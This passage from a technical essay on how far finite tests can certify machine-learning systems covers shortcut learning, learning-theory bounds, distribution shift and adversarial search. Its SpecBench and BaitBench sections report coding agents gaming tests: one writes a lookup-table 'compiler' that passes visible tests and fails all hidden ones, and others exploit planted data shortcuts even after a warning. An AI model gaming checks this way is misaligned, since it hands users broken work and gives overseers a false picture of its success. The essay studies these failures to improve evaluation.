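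Other comparisons are less favourable to scale. In the 2023 study of variance, the estimated true standard deviation was 2.08 points for the larger BERT, up from 0.21 for the smaller one. D'Amour and colleagues also tested 30 copies of a bigger image model, pretrained on about 300 million images. Pairs of copies disagreed on 25% of photographs of objects in unusual settings, compared with 51% for ResNet-50, but accuracy on images with altered contrast varied more between copies than it had for ResNet-50. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), models trained on addition split, at many sizes, into a group that handled longer sums well and a group that handled them badly.

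Fine-tuning adds variation of its own, and the amount depends on the task. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that the variance in accuracy across five seeds ranged from 0.07 on one language task to 18.22 on another. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), every fine-tuned model became substantially more harmful than the model it started from, but the size of the increase varied between seeds.

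Nobody has published this kind of experiment on the largest models. The biggest set of repeated runs that van der Wal and colleagues list is ten non-public models with seven billion parameters each, and Gopher had 40 times as many parameters as each of these. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that even fine-tuning a large model with several seeds is rare because of the cost. We therefore do not know whether a current frontier model would learn the same shortcuts if it were trained twice.

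Even if they would, the shared rule might not be the intended one. *Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) examined models that answer questions about videos. Fine-tuning taught them to exploit patterns in the wording of the questions and answer options, regardless of the amount of data, the length of training or the underlying model. It did so even though the training data had already been through a filter meant to remove questions answerable without the video. On one dataset the models also got better at using the video, so the shortcut and the intended skill developed together. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, a 2026 study of coding models, drew up to 25 programs from a model for each vaguely described task. On a large fraction of the tasks, all the programs followed the same reading of the description, so comparing them gave no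 sign that the description was vague. Those programs came from one model and not from separate training runs, but as with BERT and passive sentences, their agreement did not show that they followed the intended rule.

### How probable is a shortcut?

In the BERT experiment, none of the 100 runs got at least 60% of the misleading pairs right, so we can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of further runs of the same recipe would. Before running any checks, someone given a new model from that recipe should expect it to rely at least partly on word overlap. An ordinary test score of 84% should not change that expectation, since every run scored about 84%.

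An estimate like this requires a named shortcut, a test for it and many retrainings, and it applies only to the recipe that produced the runs. Published experiments are also not a fair sample of what training does in general. HANS tests for shortcuts that its designers thought models were likely to learn, and researchers seldom build a diagnostic test for a task on which they expect no trouble. The experiments may therefore overstate how often training produces a shortcut. They may also understate it, because they leave out shortcuts that nobody has thought of and any that all the runs share and no test reveals. Nobody has measured which of these errors is larger, so there is no general figure for the probability that a trained system follows a shortcut.

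Simplicity bias still gives a reviewer some idea of what to check. Short rules that fit the training data but fail on many other inputs should get more checks than arbitrary exceptions, and a reviewer can often list a few such rules by asking what else was true of every training example.

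## Under what assumptions is a finite check enough?

The system that read application forms with ten yes/no questions could have been following any of 2^1,024 rules, and 900 correct answers did not determine its decision on the 901st form. If we know that the system looks at one question at most, only 22 rules are possible: approve on a yes or approve on a no for each of the ten questions, always approve, and always refuse. Five answers have 32 possible patterns, and a reviewer can choose five forms so that each rule gives a different pattern. Those five checks then determine what the system does with all 1,024 forms.

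The conclusion is reliable only if the assumption holds. If the system's answers actually depend on two questions, its five answers may still match one of the 22 expected patterns, and the reviewer will be confident in a wrong conclusion. Several theorems also rely on an assumption to make a finite check sufficient, and it is usually hard to know whether a large neural network satisfies it.

### A finite list of candidates

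Random checks also work if the system's rule is on a known list *H* of candidates. Call a candidate bad if it is wrong on more than a share α of the reviewed distribution. A bad candidate survives one random check with probability below 1 − α, and so survives *m* independent checks with probability below (1 − α)^*m*, which is at most e^(−α*m*). The list holds at most |*H*| bad candidates, so the chance that any of them survives is at most |*H*|e^(−α*m*). To keep that chance below δ, the reviewer needs

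*m* ≥ (ln|*H*| + ln(1/δ)) / α

At α = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, a million candidates require about 1,700 checks, and a trillion require only about 3,100.

If the reviewer draws the checks after training has ended, the system's rule is already fixed, and about 300 checks would be enough, even without a list of candidates. The formula requires another 1,400 because it covers every candidate at once, so it still holds if training chose the rule after seeing the checks.

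The guarantee covers the error rate on the reviewed distribution but does not identify which rule the model learned. On the original CoinRun levels, "take the coin" and "move right" are both always correct, so the review cannot rule out either.

A finite check can be enough if the reviewer chooses the inputs. Martin (1976), in *Finiteness and Bounds of Complete Test Point Sets for Program Verification*, proved that a finite set of tests can establish that two programs are equivalent if both belong to a known finite set. The tests need only include, for each rival that differs from the intended program, one input on which it differs. Martin also proved that the expected number of tests is at most the logarithm of the size of the set, which for a million programs is about 14 or 20, depending on the base. That is an average, though, and some cases need many more tests. If each rival differs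 from the intended program on a different single input, the reviewer needs a separate check for every rival.

Every neural network is on a finite list, because computers store each weight with limited precision. A network with seven billion weights of 16 bits each has 2^112,000,000,000 possible settings. At α = 0.01, the formula requires nearly eight trillion checks, which would take about 250,000 years at one per second. Many settings implement the same rule, and simplicity bias makes some rules far more probable than others, so a count that used these facts might require far fewer checks. But Talwar (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, observes that many attempts to prove bounds of this general kind have failed even for fairly small networks while keeping reasonable accuracy, and doubts that they will soon succeed for larger ones.

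### Infinitely many candidates

A list of possible rules can be infinite and still be easy to check. Suppose a lender wants to approve everyone whose credit score is above some cut-off, and the reviewer knows that the system also uses a single cut-off, which could be any number. If the system's cut-off is so low that it misjudges more than 1% of applicants, it misjudges everyone in the band just below the correct cut-off that contains 1% of applicants. If its cut-off is so high that it misjudges more than 1%, it misjudges everyone in the matching band just above. The chance that *m* random checks miss at least one of these two bands is at most 2 × 0.99^*m*, which falls below 5% after about 370 checks.

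The general version uses the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a set of rules, which is the largest number of inputs on which the rules can produce every possible pattern of yes/no answers. Cut-off rules have a VC dimension of 1, because no cut-off approves the lower of two scores and refuses the higher. The set of all rules on the application forms has a VC dimension of 1,024, the number of forms.

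In the bound that Talwar quotes from learning theory, the number of random checks needed is at most a constant times

(VC dimension × ln(1/α) + ln(1/δ)) / α

With that many checks, the probability is at least 1 − δ that any two rules in the set will disagree on at least one check if they disagree on more than a share α of cases. A system that passes then disagrees with the intended rule on at most a share α of cases, provided that the set contains both the intended rule and the one the system learned.

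For large networks, the bound based on VC dimension again requires an impractical number of checks, because the VC dimension of standard designs grows at least roughly in proportion to the number of weights. A reviewer could assume a much smaller set of rules, but would then need evidence that training had kept the network within that set.

### Rules with algebraic structure

For some kinds of rule, the correct answers to different inputs constrain one another, so a reviewer can check answers against each other without knowing any of the correct ones. The standard example is the linearity test that Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld published in 1993.

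The inputs are strings of *n* bits, and adding two strings means adding them bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0. A function *f* that returns a single bit is linear if *f*(*x*) + *f*(*y*) = *f*(*x* + *y*) for every pair of strings *x* and *y*. The linear functions are the parities. Each parity depends on a fixed set of bits and returns 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. There are 2^*n* parities, one for each set of bits.

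Each trial has three steps:

1. Pick two strings *x* and *y* at random.
2. Run the system on *x*, on *y* and on *x* + *y*.
3. Pass the trial if the first two outputs add up to the third.

A linear function always passes. Let ε be the share of inputs on which *f* differs from the nearest linear function. O'Donnell and Tan (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, give a short proof that *f* passes one trial with probability at most 1 − ε. For each choice *S* of bits, let *d*(*S*) be the share of inputs on which *f* differs from the parity of *S*, and let *c*(*S*) = 1 − 2*d*(*S*). The squares of these numbers always add up to 1, and the chance of passing is

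*P*(pass) = ½ + ½ Σ *c*(*S*)³ ≤ ½ + ½ max *c*(*S*) = 1 − ε

The inequality holds because each cube is at most the corresponding square times the largest *c*(*S*). Since the trials are independent, *f* passes all *k* of them with probability at most (1 − ε)^*k*. A function that differs from every linear function on at least 1% of inputs therefore passes all 300 trials less than 5% of the time.

That calculation does not depend on the length *n*, so 900 runs of the system are enough even for 1,000-bit strings, which have 2^1,000 possible inputs. *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) says the test works because a function far from linear must break the equation in many places, so random trials will find a violation. Most properties a reviewer cares about lack this feature.

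But passing certifies only that the function is close to *some* linear function, which need not be the intended one. Two different parities disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so a system that has learned the wrong parity passes every trial and is wrong half the time. The lecture notes on communication complexity therefore treat the test as a preliminary step, with later tests to check whether the function is one of those wanted. These later tests take little work once the structure is known, because a wrong parity passes ten fresh checks against known answers only about once in a thousand attempts.

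Linearity also lets a user correct isolated errors, a technique called self-correction. Suppose *f* agrees with a linear function ℓ on all but a share ε of inputs, and a user wants ℓ(*x*) for a particular *x*. The user picks a random *y* and computes *f*(*y*) + *f*(*x* + *y*). Both *y* and *x* + *y* are uniformly random strings, so *f* is wrong on each with probability at most ε, and the result is right with probability at least 1 − 2ε. With ε = 0.01, the majority answer from three independent attempts is wrong at most about once in 850 cases. This works for every *x*, including those on which *f* itself is wrong. If *f* is the earlier rival *g*, a correct function with one exception planted at an unchecked input, the self-corrector will almost never evaluate *g* at that input.

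A test like this could apply to a network trained on arithmetic, since known equations relate the right answers to different sums. Ordinary prompts have no comparable structure. The right answers to two legal questions, for example, would not determine the answer to a third. Talwar sees some resemblance to self-correction in shuffling the options in multiple-choice questions, and cites an experiment in which this significantly lowered the scores of several models. A model clearly has a fault if its answers change with the order of the options, but no theorem implies that answers that stay the same are nearly all correct.

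### When training may have included the checks

Large models train on much of the internet, where benchmark questions circulate, so a model that scores 99% on a public benchmark may have been trained on the questions. Talwar asks what such a score can establish. In his setting, the evaluator has a random sample of cases with correct answers and sees the system's outputs on them. The developer may have had the same sample, and Talwar makes no assumption about the system or its training.

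His main negative result compares two systems that are both right on every case in the sample. On all other cases, one is always right and the other always wrong. The evaluator sees identical outputs, so it must give both systems the same estimated error rate, although their true error rates differ by the probability that a new case lies outside the sample. For at least one of them, the estimate is off by at least half that probability.

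The evaluator can therefore be accurate only if the sample contains nearly everything that comes up in use, which requires a distribution concentrated on relatively few inputs. Talwar calls such distributions amenable, and proves that concentration is also sufficient. If *k* inputs account for all but a share γ of cases, an evaluator who counts every unseen case as a failure can estimate the error rate to within γ plus a margin α that shrinks as the sample grows. In a stronger version, the evaluator estimates the concentration from the sample instead of assuming it, and produces an upper limit on the error rate. This limit is valid for any distribution (up to a stated chance of failure), but it is uninformative if cases rarely repeat.

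If the test cases are fresh and have known answers, the number needed grows as 1/α². If the cases may be familiar, it grows as *k*/α², where *k* is the number of inputs that matter, so with 1,000 such inputs the evaluator needs very roughly 1,000 times as many cases.

In some real uses, a small number of inputs accounts for enough of the use that a finite check can cover it. Talwar gives the example of a transit agency's chatbot, which has to answer "How much is a monthly pass?" correctly however often the question occurred in training. He also cites a 4.2-billion-word collection of Reddit text in which 10,000 words account for nearly 93% of the text and 100,000 for nearly 99%, so an evaluator could test a text-to-speech system on a moderate number of words. His evidence about chatbots is weaker. In a study of real ChatGPT prompts, more than 30% fell into one of 66 "tasks", which may leave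 most prompts outside them. Each task is also a category of different prompts, and a model can be right about one and wrong about the next. Inferring from one to the other therefore assumes some of the generalisation that the review was supposed to test.

Running the system on new inputs, even without knowing the right answers, can help if the intended rule belongs to a known class. But Talwar shows that it isn't enough to check that the system matches the known answers and behaves much like some rule in the class. A system could follow the intended rule on the cases with known answers and a different rule from the same class everywhere else. It would pass both checks and still be wrong about a large share of the other cases.

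Self-correction exposes a system that has only memorised the cases with known answers. For each of these cases, the evaluator ignores the system's output and works out an answer from the system's outputs on other random inputs. Memorisation no longer helps, because the corrected answers reflect the rule the system follows elsewhere. This gives efficient evaluators for parities, and for rules that depend on only a few of many yes/no inputs, when the inputs follow a suitable distribution. The evaluator still needs roughly as many known answers as it takes to identify one rule in the class. The rules people want a language model to follow also don't belong to any class with a known self-corrector.

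Talwar's negative theorem is about what he calls a very adversarial learner, so it doesn't imply that real developers' benchmark scores are usually misleading. A reviewer can also avoid the problem by writing or collecting new cases with known answers. The usual guarantees then hold for a network of any size, because they depend on an assumption about the cases, not the network. They apply only to the distribution that supplied the cases, and Talwar leaves distribution shift aside.

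### When the inputs change

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, deal with shift by letting the reviewer decline. A learning algorithm receives training cases with correct answers and deployment inputs without them. It then either rejects, or accepts and returns a rule. The procedure must satisfy two conditions:

- Soundness: if it accepts, the rule's error rate on the deployment distribution is at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ.
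- Completeness: if the deployment inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, it accepts with probability at least 1 − δ.

Without the completeness condition, an algorithm that always rejected would qualify.

The lender's case illustrates one of their methods. Suppose that in the training data the lender refused everyone who scored 600 or less and approved everyone who scored 610 or more. Any cut-off in between fits the data. The reviewer collects the scores of next month's applicants, without needing to know the right decision for any of them, and counts how many fall between 600 and 610. If only 1% do, all the remaining cut-offs agree on the other 99%, so the system is wrong about at most 1% of those applicants, whichever cut-off is correct. If 40% do, the reviewer declines to certify the system.

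A reviewer using the same reasoning would catch the CoinRun shortcut if the set of possible rules included both taking the coin and moving right. These rules can require different actions on levels with displaced coins, so the reviewer would decline to certify the agent there. But the set has to include the intended rule. A reviewer who had never considered that the coin might matter could omit that rule and then accept the agent.

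All of this assumes that one rule in the set gives the right answers both in training and in deployment. When none does, the guarantee weakens by a quantity called λ, the smallest total of training error and deployment error that any single rule in the set can achieve. A standard bound, which Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, takes as his starting point, is

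deployment error ≤ training error + λ + discrepancy

The discrepancy is the largest increase, from training inputs to deployment inputs, in the system's disagreement with any rule in the set. A reviewer can, at least in principle, estimate it without correct answers, because it depends only on what the system and the candidate rules output. But Stavropoulos notes that λ generally can't be estimated without correct answers from deployment. He proves a sharper bound without the training-error term, but λ remains. Klivans and colleagues had already shown that some dependence on λ is unavoidable.

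If the lender raises its cut-off from 605 to 650 while the same sorts of people keep applying, the distribution of scores stays the same, but the old system is wrong about everyone in between. In *Certifying Whether to Adapt* (2026), a standard measure of the distance between two sets of inputs stayed at exactly zero while the relation between inputs and right answers changed. *Available Guardrails* (2026) contrasts two kinds of shift in systems that answer only when they are confident enough. When the mix of request types changed, reweighting the old data restored the share of correct answers to 93.5%, though the system then answered fewer than half of the requests. When the right answers changed but the inputs did not, the inputs gave no basis for reweighting. Recalibrating with fresh answers helped when the change was small, though the system then answered about half as many requests.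 After a larger change, the recalibrated system answered none.

Even where λ is zero, the theorems cover only fairly simple rules. Klivans and colleagues give efficient algorithms for rules that draw one flat boundary through the space of inputs, for combinations of a few such boundaries, and for small decision trees, when the training inputs follow a particular known distribution. For monotone rules, under which changing an input variable from no to yes can never turn an approval into a refusal, they prove that any such algorithm needs time exponential in the number of input variables. Ordinary learning, which assumes no shift, is much faster for these rules.

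Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift*, separate the test from the training, so a user with a sample of deployment inputs could check a classifier that somebody else trained. They had users of large pretrained models in mind. Some of their tests also accept harmless shifts. But their theorems still concern simple geometric rules and shallow circuits.

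*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gave the first results for neural networks a year later. The running time is manageable for networks with one hidden layer of a standard type and well-behaved training inputs. For a broader class of networks, it grows as 2 raised to a power of roughly *k*^1.5 × 2^(*t*−1)/ε, where *k* is the number of units in the first hidden layer and *t* is the depth. With 100 units, a depth of three and ε = 0.1, that power is about 40,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. Current language models have thousands of units per layer and dozens of layers, and the theorem does not cover their transformer design.

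The algorithm assumes that some small network describes the right answers reasonably well, and then fits its own rule, essentially a polynomial, to the training data. The guarantee applies to that polynomial, not to a network that a developer has already trained. A reviewer with a sample of deployment inputs might do better to pay people to work out the right answers for a few hundred of them, since checking against those answers requires no assumption about the network.

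## What does testing on shifted data add?

A reviewer who examines a system before release has no deployment inputs to sample. Reviewers usually use a shifted test instead, which is a set of cases that have known answers and differ from the training data in a chosen way, such as scans from another hospital.

Testing on new cases from the training distribution cannot expose a shortcut that works on all of them, as in CoinRun's original levels. If the shortcut works on nearly all of them, such a test can even favour a model that uses it. A simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a colour feature that agreed with the correct label 98% of the time and a shape feature that was less reliable, but equally reliable in every setting. Ordinary training produced a model that relied on colour and scored about 99% on its training data, while a model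 restricted to shape scored about 85%. When the test data reversed the colours, the colour model fell to 14% and the shape model stayed near 85%.

The shift also has to be large enough. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) describes experiments on images of coloured digits. The colour matched the label in 90% of one group of images and 80% of another, and a third group reversed the relationship. The standard training methods did well on the first two groups and badly on the reversed one. A rule that used only colour would lose just ten points between the 90% and 80% groups, which a reviewer could easily attribute to harder images. *SpurAudio* (2026), a benchmark for recognising sounds from a few examples, likewise reports that accuracy fell when background noise stopped being a reliable cue, and fell further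 when the test clips of one class mostly had the backgrounds of other classes.

### Severity

The philosopher Deborah Mayo argues that passing a test supports a claim to the extent that failure would have been likely if the claim were false. She calls a test severe if it meets this standard. A thousand ordinary CoinRun levels are a severe test of whether the agent can cope with unfamiliar obstacles, but they don't test whether it goes for the coin, because that would require moving the coin.

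Only discriminating checks make a test severe against a named shortcut. If 2% of the test cases are discriminating and the reviewer fails the system for a single error, about 150 random checks bring the shortcut's chance of passing below 5%, by the same calculation as for a bad candidate on a finite list. If every check is discriminating, one is enough. But many reviewers tolerate some errors. A reviewer who accepts up to 5% errors will nearly always pass a shortcut that is wrong on 2% of cases, and adding more cases of the same kind makes that pass more certain.

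A test that is good at detecting one shortcut may be unable to detect another. *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article from Stanford University's HAI institute, describes a model meant to detect collapsed lungs in X-ray scans. Many of the scans of collapsed lungs showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis, and the model used the tube as a cue. The pneumonia classifier in Geirhos and colleagues similarly used a hospital's metal token.

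In a hypothetical training set with both cues, every collapsed lung appears with a tube and a token, and healthy lungs appear with neither. The reviewer has two shifted tests, each with equal numbers of collapsed and healthy lungs. One uses scans from before treatment, so there are no tubes, but the tokens appear as in training. The other uses scans of treated patients from a hospital without tokens, so only the tubes appear as in training.

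| Rule the model learned | Scans like the training data | No tubes | No tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examine the lung | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Look for a tube | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Look for a token | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Look for either | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On scans without tubes, the tube rule calls every lung healthy, so it misses every collapsed one. At the hospital without tokens, it makes no mistakes. The token rule does the reverse, so each test exposes only one of these two shortcuts. The rule in the last row passes both tests because each test removes only one of its two cues. A model could plausibly learn that rule, since both cues were useful in training. Scans with neither cue would expose all three shortcuts, but the reviewer would have to think of both cues first.

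A cue can also mislead a model without being associated with any answer. *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) describes a model that classifies people's gender from photographs. If everyone in the training photographs has black hair, the model becomes less confident about people with grey hair. If hair colour is instead correlated with gender in training, reversing that correlation in the test photographs reverses the model's answers. Detecting the first fault requires test photographs with new hair colours, and detecting the second requires familiar hair colours paired differently with gender.

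### Testing features together

Software offers a natural shifted test, because people use a program's features together even if its developers tested them one at a time. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) contains 30 programming tasks for coding agents, which are language models that write, run and revise code. The tasks range from a parser for a common data format, about 1,500 lines long in the researchers' own version, to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines.

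For each task, the agent receives a written specification, some starter code and a suite of visible tests, 59 on average. Each visible test exercises a single feature. A hidden suite, with an average of 93 tests, combines the features. In the database task, for instance, the visible tests check separately that the program can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups, while a hidden test may require all three in one query. The specification already demands these combinations, and the researchers' own program for each task passes both suites. They measure the gap

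Δ = *s*_val − *s*_test

where *s*_val is the share of visible tests that a program passes and *s*_test is the share of hidden tests.

Over roughly 2,000 runs, visible scores were close to 100% for nearly every combination of model and method, but hidden scores varied widely. Claude Code, one of the three agent programs, had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points between the two scores under all three search strategies for choosing which drafts to refine. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but the gap was never zero. The 90th-percentile gap, which only a tenth of runs exceed, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the researchers' own program. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. Size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (*R*² = 0.21), so it predicts the gap on any one task poorly.

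The most blatant case came from the task of writing a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. Codex, another of the agents, ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a 2,900-line table and wrote a "compiler" that looked them up. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search strategy, AIDE, discarded it for the lookup table because the table's visible score was higher. (Three of the paper's four authors helped to develop AIDE, so they had no obvious motive to exaggerate this failure.)

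Zhao and colleagues call Δ the reward hacking gap and say that a positive value reflects gaming. But the hidden tests are also harder, so an imperfect program written without any gaming should still do worse on them. If each feature works in 95% of its uses, independently of the others, a query that needs four features will work about 81% of the time. That produces a 14-point gap without gaming. The genuine compiler had a gap of ten points. Weaker models had larger gaps, as we would also expect from ordinary incompetence.

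The researchers' own inspection supports this objection, since they found that deliberate exploits were rare and that most failures came from features that did not work together or from unhandled edge cases. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones because it handled each kind of operation separately, so its grouping code could not find columns that a join had introduced. The researchers accept that this was not deliberate. An earlier study by the same team, included as an appendix, has a similar problem. The team counted an attempt to speed up GPU code as reward hacking if the code ran faster in isolation but did not speed up a full training run. They counted 73.8% of attempts this way, but a faster component will hardly speed up a system that spends little time on it.

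For someone deciding whether to rely on a visible pass, the size of the gap matters more than its cause. The database program is unfit for combined queries whether the agent that wrote it cheated or did not know better. But the remedy depends on the cause. When the researchers added combined tests to the visible suite, the gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9, so the agent could evidently do the work once the tests covered it. On the compiler task the gap grew by 25 points, and on several others it hardly moved, which suggests that the agents found those combinations difficult.

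### Shortcuts planted on purpose

An experiment can better distinguish reliance on a shortcut from incompetence if the hidden test is no harder than the public one for a system that ignores the shortcut. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) uses three artificial prediction tasks designed this way. In each, an agent writes a program to predict a target from 50 numerical features and tries to improve its score on a public test. The researchers plant a shortcut in the public data and remove it from a hidden test that the agent never sees.

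In one task, the rows of data come from particular entities, such as users or devices, and the target for a row from entity *e* is

*y* = β·*x* + *b*_*e* + noise

The first term, β·*x*, depends on the features and accounts for about 40% of the variation. The offset *b*_*e* is specific to each entity and accounts for another 40%, and the rest is noise. The same entities appear in the training data and the public test, so a program can estimate an entity's offset by averaging its training targets. The hidden test has new entities, whose offsets cannot be estimated, so averaging doesn't help there. A program that predicts from β·*x* alone should do about equally well on both tests.

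In another task, the training data contains near-copies of each public test row with the same target. In the third task, the labels are coin flips, so no honest method can reliably exceed 50%.

Prasad and colleagues ran seven agents and had two language models judge whether each submitted program was reward hacking. On average, the judges classified 57.1% of 1,258 runs as reward hacking, with rates for individual agents from 20.8% to 76.1%. The rate was 82.5% on the task with repeated entities, 72.5% on the one with near-copies and 16.3% on the one with coin flips. In half of the runs, the instructions included an explicit warning against exploiting overlapping entities, duplicates and similar quirks. The warning lowered the average rate by only 6.2 percentage points, and one agent accounted for much of the change. In 59% of the runs that both judges classified as reward hacking, a further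 language-model judge found that the agent's notes identified the shortcut or questioned the method, which makes incompetence alone a poor explanation for those runs.

On the tasks scored by prediction error, the median gap between public and hidden error was about 1.0 for runs judged to be reward hacking and 0.01 for the others. The judges had seen the hidden scores, so this difference does not independently confirm their verdicts, and Prasad and colleagues present it as a check on consistency. On an earlier benchmark, EvilGenie, language-model judges detected reward hacking better than held-out tests did. That comparison is impossible here because the judges used the hidden results.

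It is also debatable whether averaging an entity's past targets is a fault. A shop that predicts spending by returning customers, for example, should use their past spending. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) observes that researchers typically call a correlation spurious when it fails to hold beyond the data at hand, so the label depends on where the system will be used. Agents without the warning were told to get the lowest error on the public test, but not that the hidden entities would be new. The runs with the warning are therefore the fairer measure of misconduct, and their average rate was still 54.0%. For a reviewer, all the runs show that a system can have an excellent public score and still perform poorly on new entities.

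### Does ordinary accuracy predict accuracy under shift?

Shifted tests take time and money, and they would add little if the models that do best on ordinary tests also did best under shift. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found strong correlations between ordinary and shifted accuracy for a wide range of models and shifts, including new versions of standard image collections, satellite pictures and wildlife photographs. After a simple transformation of the scores, the models lay close to a straight line when one accuracy was plotted against the other. The correlation was weaker for some artificial image corruptions and for a dataset of tissue slides from different hospitals.

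Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, derived necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on a shortcut, and showed that the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading benchmarks they examined still show the line, so they conclude that these benchmarks do not test for harmful shortcuts, much as the 80% group of coloured digits is a poor test for reliance on colour. Many researchers had instead taken the line to mean that harmful shortcuts are rare in practice.

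A defender of the line could reply that many of the benchmark shifts are real, between actual hospitals or cameras, and that if real shifts seldom break shortcuts, then shortcuts seldom matter. This is a fair point about typical performance, but the benchmarks are not a random sample of the shifts that will occur in deployment. A shift that breaks a shortcut may also be rare and still matter most, as with a collapsed lung that no doctor has yet diagnosed.

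More recent evidence suggests that harmful shortcuts may be present even in benchmarks where models with higher ordinary accuracy also tend to have higher accuracy on shifted data. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained hundreds or thousands of models for each dataset and searched the shifted test cases for subsets on which the models with higher ordinary accuracy did worse. In a chest X-ray task, with a separate hospital collection as the shifted test, the correlation between ordinary and shifted accuracy was 0.86 over all the test scans. On a subset of 55,000 scans, 77% of the total, it was −0.60. The models with higher ordinary accuracy did so much better on the remaining scans that their overall scores were still higher.

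A search for negative correlations will tend to find some by chance, so the researchers chose each subset using one group of models and tested it on others. Random subsets kept the positive correlation. The cases that models most often got wrong showed almost no correlation, so general difficulty does not explain the reversal. The subsets varied greatly in size. In a collection of drawings and photographs, the largest subset with a clear negative correlation was about 6% of the test set. The researchers say some datasets may have no such subset. The published abstract is more cautious than the preprint. It says the line "can be an artifact" of combining different kinds of case, while the preprint says it often is.

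An article by MIT's electrical engineering department (EECS), *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, quotes one of the researchers as saying that the model with the best average performance could be the worst for 6–75% of new data. That is a stronger claim than a correlation of −0.60 supports, because a model that is good on average could still do well on the subset. There is still reason to examine results for separate groups of cases, because a single average would conceal that the X-ray models with better overall scores did worse on patients with pleural conditions (disorders of the lining around the lungs).

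The training method can also reverse the usual positive correlation between ordinary and shifted accuracy, even when the test stays the same. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), models trained on coloured digits with some incorrect labels showed a negative correlation if they fitted every label exactly. The correlation was positive if the labels were clean or if training stopped before the models had fitted the errors.

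All this evidence comes from image models and fairly small text models. The text models in the 2025 search for subsets ranged from BERT to GPT-2, so the results give little direct guidance about current frontier systems. Even a perfect line relating ordinary scores to shifted scores would not make shifted tests unnecessary, because a reviewer needs shifted results from other models to locate the line. A model on the line may also score 95% on the ordinary test and 60% on the shifted one. And the line is little help in distinguishing models with nearly equal ordinary scores, such as the retrained copies that D'Amour and colleagues found to diverge on stress tests.

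### Someone has to think of the shift

The designers of BaitBench could remove each shortcut from the hidden test because they had planted it. A reviewer of an ordinary system has to guess what the shortcuts might be, and even a very thorough test suite can leave out a whole kind of case. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a 186,000-line compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under continuous human supervision. It passed the GCC torture suite, a widely used set of more than 900 C programs for testing compilers.

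On the compiler tests in SpecBench, the compiler passed 97.8% of the single-feature suite and 83.3% of the hidden suite. It handled over 97% of the valid programs that combined features, so combining features was not the problem. Most of its failures came from 61 hidden tests that contain invalid programs, which a compiler should reject. For example, it accepted a program that passed three numbers to a function that takes two, and another that assigned text to a numerical variable. The torture suite doesn't test for such failures because it only checks that correct programs run correctly.

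Adding tests of invalid programs would fill this gap, and a compiler that passed them would be better. The larger suite would still be finite, so some rule other than the intended one would also pass every test. Zhao and colleagues likewise say that their hidden tests cannot prove that a program meets its whole specification.

All 900 programs in the torture suite were valid, and someone looking for what they had in common might have noticed this. But the programs also shared many other features, most of which don't matter. Neither a list of everything they shared nor another 900 valid programs would have shown which feature to vary.

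## What does an adversarial search for failures add?

An adversarial search uses a program to look for inputs that make a system fail. Random checks estimate how often the system fails on typical cases, whereas an adversarial search tests whether a failure can be found within a set limit on time or queries.

A system can do very well by the first measure and badly by the second. The program KataGo plays the board game Go better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents specifically to beat it, and these won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings. The opponents did not play Go well, but they led KataGo into serious blunders. Human experts could learn the method and use it unaided to beat superhuman programs. This weakness would have been hard to predict from KataGo's results against strong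 conventional players.

### Proposing, scoring and refining

Most automated searches repeatedly run the system on a batch of inputs, score how close each input came to causing a failure, and alter the highest-scoring inputs to make the next batch. The scores need to vary by degree, because scores that only distinguish failure from success give the search no guidance until it has found a failure.

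Some searches also estimate how rare the failure is. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, describe a method called multilevel splitting, which starts with a random population of inputs. In each round, the program discards the inputs that score below a threshold, copies the survivors, alters the copies slightly while keeping them above the threshold, and then raises the threshold. If *s* is the score, *L*₁ < *L*₂ < … are the thresholds, *L*₀ is minus infinity and the last threshold τ marks a failure, then

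*P*(*s* ≥ τ) = the product over all rounds *k* of *P*(*s* ≥ *L*_*k* given *s* ≥ *L*_(*k*−1))

If a tenth of the inputs are kept in each of six rounds, the probability of failure is about one in a million, and the program can estimate this with fewer than a million inputs.

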